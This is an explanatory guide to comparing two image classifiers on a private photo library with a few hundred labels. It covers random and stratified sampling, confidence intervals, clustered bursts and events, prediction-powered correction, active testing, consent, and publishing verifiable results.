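Label-free estimates can be many points off without warning, but a few hundred labelled photographs are enough to expose a large error. Suppose someone has 20,000 photographs on a phone, wants to choose between two classifiers, A and B, and has time to label about 400 of them. At 26 seconds each, the median for the trained labellers in Shankar and colleagues' study, that takes nearly three hours. How much the owner learns depends mostly on how they choose the photographs.

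### Deciding what to measure

The owner should write down the question the test is meant to answer before running either classifier. Otherwise, they may be tempted to choose the label list or scoring rule that favours the classifier they already like.

Suppose the owner wants to browse the library by subject, with one tag per photograph from a list of 150 everyday words such as "dog", "teapot" and "receipt". Adding "none of these" to the list gives every photograph a correct answer. If the owner doesn't mind whether a kitchen snapshot is tagged "teapot" or "toaster", any valid word can count as correct. Average accuracy over all photographs is then a sensible measure, but it would be a poor one for somebody who mainly wants to find rare things. If 50 of the 20,000 photographs show teapots, a random sample of 400 will contain about one of them.

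The owner also has to decide whether average accuracy is enough. Measuring accuracy well on one group, such as dim photographs, requires a different sample.

### Drawing the sample

If the owner picks photographs from memory or while scrolling, the sample will favour striking pictures, which tend to be sharp, well lit and centred on one subject. The same kind of selection makes ImageNet easy. Choosing files from the full list with a random number generator avoids this bias.

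To make sure the sample covers the whole library, the owner can divide the list by month and setting, then draw from each part in proportion to its size. If December has 12% of the photographs, it gets 48 of the 400 places. In *PAL-Bench* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), ten volunteers each examined 200 photographs from their own albums, drawn at random from groups defined by month and type of event.

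For n independent photographs and an accuracy of p, the 95% interval extends on either side of the result by

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 400 photographs and 70% accuracy, the margin of error is 4.5 percentage points, so the accuracy on the whole library is probably between 65.5% and 74.5%. The size of the library hardly affects this interval, so 400 photographs from a library of 200,000 would give almost the same one. Halving the interval takes four times as many labels, or nearly twelve hours of work.

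Intervals for parts of the library are wider than for the whole. If 10% of the photographs are dim, a random sample of 400 contains about 40 of them, and an accuracy of 60% on those 40 is uncertain by 15 points either way. Labelling 100 dim photographs and 300 others would reduce this to about 10 points. The owner would then have to calculate overall accuracy as 0.1 times the accuracy on dim photographs plus 0.9 times the accuracy on the rest. The uncertainty in overall accuracy would grow from 4.5 to 4.7 points either way. A program can find the dim photographs from their pixels, so the owner doesn't need to label any photographs to form the groups.

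Grouping photographs by the classifier's confidence can make the overall accuracy estimate more precise. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of the three quarters of the library where it is most confident and on 40% of the remaining quarter, which makes 70% overall. If the owner draws 300 photographs from the confident group and 100 from the other, the margin of error shrinks from 4.5 to 4.2 points. Without groups, the same precision would take about 467 labels instead of 400.

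The gain is larger when confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tested such grouping on a zero-shot classifier. It cut the number of labels needed by a factor of about ten on CIFAR-10 and about five on a collection of car photographs, but did not reduce it on frames from a simulated 3D environment. They recommend drawing from each group in proportion to its size, which was reliable across their tests. The owner cannot know the gain in advance, but the only extra work is running the classifier over the library.

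### Bursts and events

People often take several shots of the same thing, and a classifier that gets one of them wrong will probably get the others wrong too. Suppose the owner picks 100 random places in the library and labels a burst of four photographs at each. If overall accuracy is 70% and the correlation in correctness between photographs in the same burst is 0.5, a photograph has an 85% chance of being classified correctly when another from its burst is, and a 35% chance when the other is not. The later photographs in each burst therefore add less information than the first.

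For bursts of m photographs with correlation r, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

For the 400 photographs, this is 400 / 2.5 = 160. The 95% interval is then about 7 points either way instead of 4.5.

Drawing photographs one at a time avoids most of this loss. If the library consists of 5,000 bursts of four, 400 random photographs will include only about a dozen pairs from the same burst. The simple formula then works well for accuracy on this library. It is too optimistic for next year's photographs, because the library covers a limited number of holidays, rooms and parties, and next year will bring others. For example, twenty pictures from one beach holiday are weak evidence about accuracy on a skiing trip, however carefully the owner drew them.

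Sampling by event makes this limit visible. It can also speed up labelling, since the owner recalls each occasion only once. A program can identify events from the photographs' timestamps. In *PhotoBench*, Xu, Shan and colleagues (2026) grouped photographs from personal albums this way, using an adaptive four-hour window and requiring at least three images per event.

Because events differ greatly in size, the owner should choose them with probability proportional to their number of photographs, then label the same number from each. If the owner instead chose events with equal probability and labelled three photographs from each, a photograph from a three-photograph dinner would be 200 times as likely to enter the sample as one from a 600-photograph holiday. For a given number of labels, the result is more precise if they are spread over many events than if they are concentrated in a few.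 Even if the owner labels by event, each classifier should receive the photographs one at a time, because GPT-4o's accuracy changed when Kisel and colleagues sent it similar images together.

To calculate an interval that allows for similar photographs, the owner can resample whole events, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

1. From the events in the sample, draw the same number of events at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
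2. Keep all the labelled photographs from each drawn event and calculate the accuracy.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare the two classifiers, the owner calculates the difference between their accuracies in each round instead.

Ignoring events can make a chance difference look real. *Where Does Personalization Reside in Photo Editing?* (Qian, 2026) compared two ways of predicting how a professional photographer would adjust the exposure of 1,448 photographs from 11 shoots. The difference in average error was very small. A test that treated the photographs as independent gave a p-value of 0.027, which most researchers would call significant, but resampling whole shoots gave 0.51. The task was not classification, but the same problem arises whenever errors tend to be similar within an event. Eleven shoots are also very few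 for this method, and Qian treats the resulting p-values as descriptive. A photo library usually has hundreds of events, so its owner can easily sample more.

### Correcting a label-free estimate

A few labels can also correct a label-free estimate that covers the whole library. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. To apply it to accuracy, let y be 1 if the classifier's answer for a photograph is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let f be the label-free method's prediction of y. Then

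corrected accuracy = average f over the library − average (f − y) over the labelled photographs

Suppose a label-free method estimates Classifier A's accuracy at 65% on the whole library. The owner labels 200 randomly chosen photographs and finds that the classifier's accuracy on them is 58%, while the method's estimate for the same photographs is 66%. The method is 8 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the library is 65 − 8 = 57%.

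The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the method is badly wrong, because the labelled photographs measure its average error. This includes errors that no label-free method could detect by itself, such as confident mistakes that several classifiers share. The 95% interval extends on either side by

1.96 × √(s²₍f−y₎ / n + s²₍f₎ / N)

where n is the number of labelled photographs, N is the number of unlabelled ones, and the two s² terms are the variances of f − y and f. With N near 20,000, the second term is tiny, so precision depends on how well the method predicts which individual answers are correct. A method that gets the average right but the individual photographs wrong is of little use for this purpose.

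Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, point out that poor predictions can make the corrected interval wider than the interval from labels alone. Their solution is to multiply the predictions by a weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same weighted estimate to reduce the human labelling needed for evaluation. In the example, it is

58% + λ × (65% − 66%)

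Setting λ to 0 ignores the predictions, and setting it to 1 applies the full correction. The best value depends on how closely f and y vary together, which the labelled photographs also show. The table assumes the method makes a yes-or-no prediction for each photograph, as it would with a confidence threshold. The table compares a good method, wrong on 36 of the 200 labelled photographs, with a weak one, wrong on 84. Both methods give the same averages.

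| | Labels alone | Full correction | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good method | 58.0% ± 6.8 | 57.0% ± 5.8 | 57.4% ± 5.3 (λ = 0.65) |
| Weak method | 58.0% ± 6.8 | 57.0% ± 8.9 | 57.9% ± 6.8 (λ = 0.12) |

With the weak method, the full correction is worse than using only the labels, but with the best λ it does no harm. Even the good method helps only modestly. Without the predictions, the owner would need about 330 labels to get an interval of 5.3 points, so the predictions save about 130 labels, or roughly an hour of labeling.

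The guarantee has two conditions that an owner could easily break. The labelled photographs must be a random sample of the library, so 200 pictures from an old captioned album won't do. The label-free method must also not have been trained on the labels used to correct it. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a way to use the same 200 labels to improve the method as well. The owner trains the method on part of the labels, measures its error on the rest, and repeats this with different parts until every label has been used for both.

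The formula for the interval also assumes independent photographs. If the owner sampled by event, resampling whole events and recalculating the corrected estimate each time gives a safer interval.

This correction predates machine learning, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator, as both Angelopoulos and colleagues and Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge. Fogliato and colleagues also found that it adds little when the sample is already grouped by predicted accuracy, so an owner who has done the grouping can leave it out.

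### Choosing which photographs to label

Active testing is another way to reduce labelling. It gives photographs a higher chance of being drawn if they seem more informative, usually because the classifier is likely to be wrong on them. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) notes that work on active testing typically ignores the time and resources needed for anything except labelling, which suits an owner with a fast computer and little time to label.

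*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) explains that choosing photographs the classifier is likely to get wrong makes it look worse than it is. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 20% of its 15,000 most confident answers and 60% of the other 5,000, for a true error of 30%. If the owner labels 200 photographs from each group, 40 of the confident answers and 120 of the others will be wrong, which suggests an error of 40%.

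Weighting each photograph by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects this bias. The confident photographs were a third as likely to enter the sample as the others, so each gets a weight of 1.5 and each of the others gets 0.5. The weighted error rate is (40 × 1.5 + 120 × 0.5) / 400 = 30%, which is correct.

In the full method, the owner labels one photograph at a time, and each choice can depend on the labels so far. If M is the total number of labels and q is the probability with which the method picked the m-th photograph from those still unlabelled, that photograph's weight is

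v = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

When all the remaining photographs are equally likely to be selected, the weight is 1, as in an ordinary random sample. Every photograph must have some chance of selection. If the owner labelled only the 400 least confident answers, they could not use any weighting to estimate how many confident answers were wrong.

Kossen and colleagues recommend using a separate model, which they call a surrogate, to predict the classifier's mistakes, because the classifier's own predictions can't reveal the errors it makes with high confidence. In their experiments, active testing estimated a classifier's average loss much more precisely than random sampling with the same number of labels.

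For accuracy, however, the benefit can disappear. In the example, the weighted estimate has an interval of 4.5 points, the same as an ordinary random sample and slightly wider than the 4.2 points from drawing 300 confident photographs and 100 others. Each confident mistake counts 1.5 times, so chance variation in the number of these mistakes changes the estimate more. The rule Kossen and colleagues derive for accuracy selects each photograph with probability proportional to its true chance of error. Under the variance formula, this rule gives the same precision as an ordinary random sample unless some photographs have no chance of error. For a single accuracy figure, grouping by confidence is simpler and at least as good in this case.

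Choosing photographs carefully is much more useful for comparing two classifiers, A and B. As in McNemar's test, only photographs on which A and B disagree can affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on 5,000 of the 20,000 photographs. A random sample of 400 would contain about 100 of these. If A alone is right on 46 of them and B alone on 30, A leads by 4 points, but the margin of error is 4.3 points, so the two could be equally accurate.

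If the owner takes all 400 photographs from the 5,000 on which A and B disagree and finds the same proportions, A alone is right on 184 and B alone on 120. The estimated lead is again (184 − 120) / 400 × 25% = 4 points, but the interval narrows to ±2.1 points, so A is very probably better. These labels don't measure accuracy on the other 15,000 photographs. An owner who also wants to know how accurate the better classifier is can draw half of the 400 photographs at random from the whole library.

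### What real albums look like

PhotoBench and PAL-Bench, both from 2026, show two ways of doing research on personal albums. Xu and colleagues bought complete albums with the sellers' consent. Sellers could flag sensitive pictures, and experts removed or masked images such as identity cards and confidential documents. The team otherwise avoided pruning the albums, so blurred shots and near-identical bursts stayed in. The final dataset contains 3,582 images from three albums, taken between 2018 and 2025.

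Portraits make up 7.3% of one of the three albums, 24.6% of another and 43.5% of the third. A classifier that handles portraits badly could do well on the first album and poorly on the third, so even a precise score on one album is only a rough guide to performance on another.

PhotoBench tests photo search rather than classification, so it doesn't provide top-1 accuracy. But some of its 1,188 queries ask for pictures that aren't in the collection, and the correct response is to return nothing. The search functions of six phones did so for 49% to 82% of these queries. Nine systems in which a language model operated search tools did so for only 7% to 35%, although most of them were better than the phones at finding pictures that were there. This is another reason to score photographs that belong under "none of these" separately.

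Yan and colleagues took the opposite approach and published 36,659 records based on synthetic photographs, because they considered it impossible to release real albums with full details of the people in them. The ten volunteers' audit checked whether real albums have the features that the synthetic ones were built to test. The volunteers worked on their own devices and reported only totals.

In the median volunteer's sample, 17% of the photographs contained readable text, compared with 82.4% in the synthetic albums. The volunteers counted by eye, while software read the synthetic pictures, but this difference in method is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Misleading words can confuse image-text models, so a classifier's score on the synthetic albums could differ considerably from its score on real ones. Ten volunteers are too few to establish what albums in general contain, as Yan and colleagues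 acknowledge. Still, anyone who plans to use a public or synthetic substitute can check their own library the same way. Counting how many of 200 random photographs contain text, faces or none of the listed objects takes much less time than labelling them fully.

### Consent and running the models

The owner of a photo library can't consent to a test on behalf of everyone in the pictures. In PAL-Bench's audit, the median album contained 11 recurring people besides the owner, so it is practical to ask those who appear most often. The owner can't ask every stranger in a street scene, but keeping the photographs on the owner's computer and labelling only objects reduces the risk to these people. If someone objects, the owner should remove that person's pictures before drawing the sample and report how many were removed.

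In *Quantifying the human visual exposome with vision language models*, Rominger, Schwerdtfeger and colleagues (2026) ran open-weight models locally on 2,674 photographs that 106 people had taken of their surroundings. An ethics committee approved the study, participants gave informed consent, and the photographs stayed on hardware that the researchers controlled. Their machine had eight data-centre processors, far more than most owners of private collections have.

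Smaller or compressed models can run on a home computer, but compression can change a model's answers. Qian compressed a model with 4 billion parameters to fit into 8 gigabytes of memory and found that it behaved differently from the full version. The owner should therefore test the exact version they intend to use.

### The bias from leaving photographs out

Removing sensitive photographs protects people but changes the collection. Suppose the owner of 20,000 photographs removes 3,000, mostly documents and medical pictures, and the classifier gets 70% of the rest right. If it gets only 40% of the removed ones right, its accuracy on the whole collection is 65.5%. If nobody tests the removed photographs, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 59.5% to 74.5%, and a larger sample of the remaining photographs won't narrow that range.

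Testing only photographs that the owner would be willing to publish leaves accuracy on the rest of the library unknown. In PAL-Bench's audit, a median of 21% of photographs were suitable for sharing publicly. If a classifier were 70% accurate on that 21%, its accuracy on the whole library could be anywhere from 15% to 94%. Masking can also distort the results, because a classifier may respond to the mask instead of the object.

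The best solution is for the owner to include sensitive photographs in the sample, label them privately and add only the number of right and wrong answers to the totals. This isn't possible when the photographs were never taken. Participants in Rominger and colleagues' study received seven random alarms a day for a week and could decline to take a picture. They took 2,674 photographs, about half of the 5,194 that full participation would have produced, and the moments they didn't photograph may well have been more private.

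### Publishing results without the photographs

The owner of a private test set can at least prove that it didn't change after the results came in. The owner first makes a fixed copy of the library, since people keep editing and deleting photographs. In Qian's study, 74 of the photographer's recorded settings changed between two scans of the same collection. Before running the classifiers, the owner publishes a cryptographic hash of the list of sampled photographs and their labels. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and any change to the file changes the code. If someone later has doubts, a trusted person can visit, examine the photographs and check that the list matches the published hash.

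A single hash of the whole list is safer than one for each photograph. With separate hashes, anyone who had a copy of a photograph could find out whether it was in the test.

Qian promises to release the evaluation code, the rules for dividing the data, hashes of the frozen files, summary statistics and a synthetic example for running the code. The photographs, the photographer's settings, the image embeddings and any trained models that might have memorised the pictures stay private. Rominger and colleagues share their code and the models' ratings of each photograph, but not the photographs. Ratings or answers for individual pictures let others redo the statistics, but they reveal more about people's lives than totals do. An owner who publishes totals should still merge very small groups, because even a count of one hospital photograph can be revealing.

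Outsiders can run the published code on their own photo libraries to see whether one classifier still beats another, though this doesn't verify the original figure. PhotoBench's public images allow closer checking, but there is a risk that classifiers have been trained on them.

### What a report should state

A report on a private test should give:

- the intended use, the label space and the scoring rule, and whether the owner fixed them before running the classifiers
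- the size of the library, the period it covers, and how many photographs the owner left out and why
- how the owner drew the sample, including any groups and weights, and how many photographs and events it contains
- who labelled the photographs and whether they had seen any classifier's answers
- the exact version of each classifier, its prompts and any compression
- each classifier's accuracy and the difference between them, with intervals that allow for similar photographs
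- separate results for photographs with no listed object and for any group chosen in advance
- any label-free estimate, both before and after correction
- who gave consent, what stays private, and the hash of the sample and its labels
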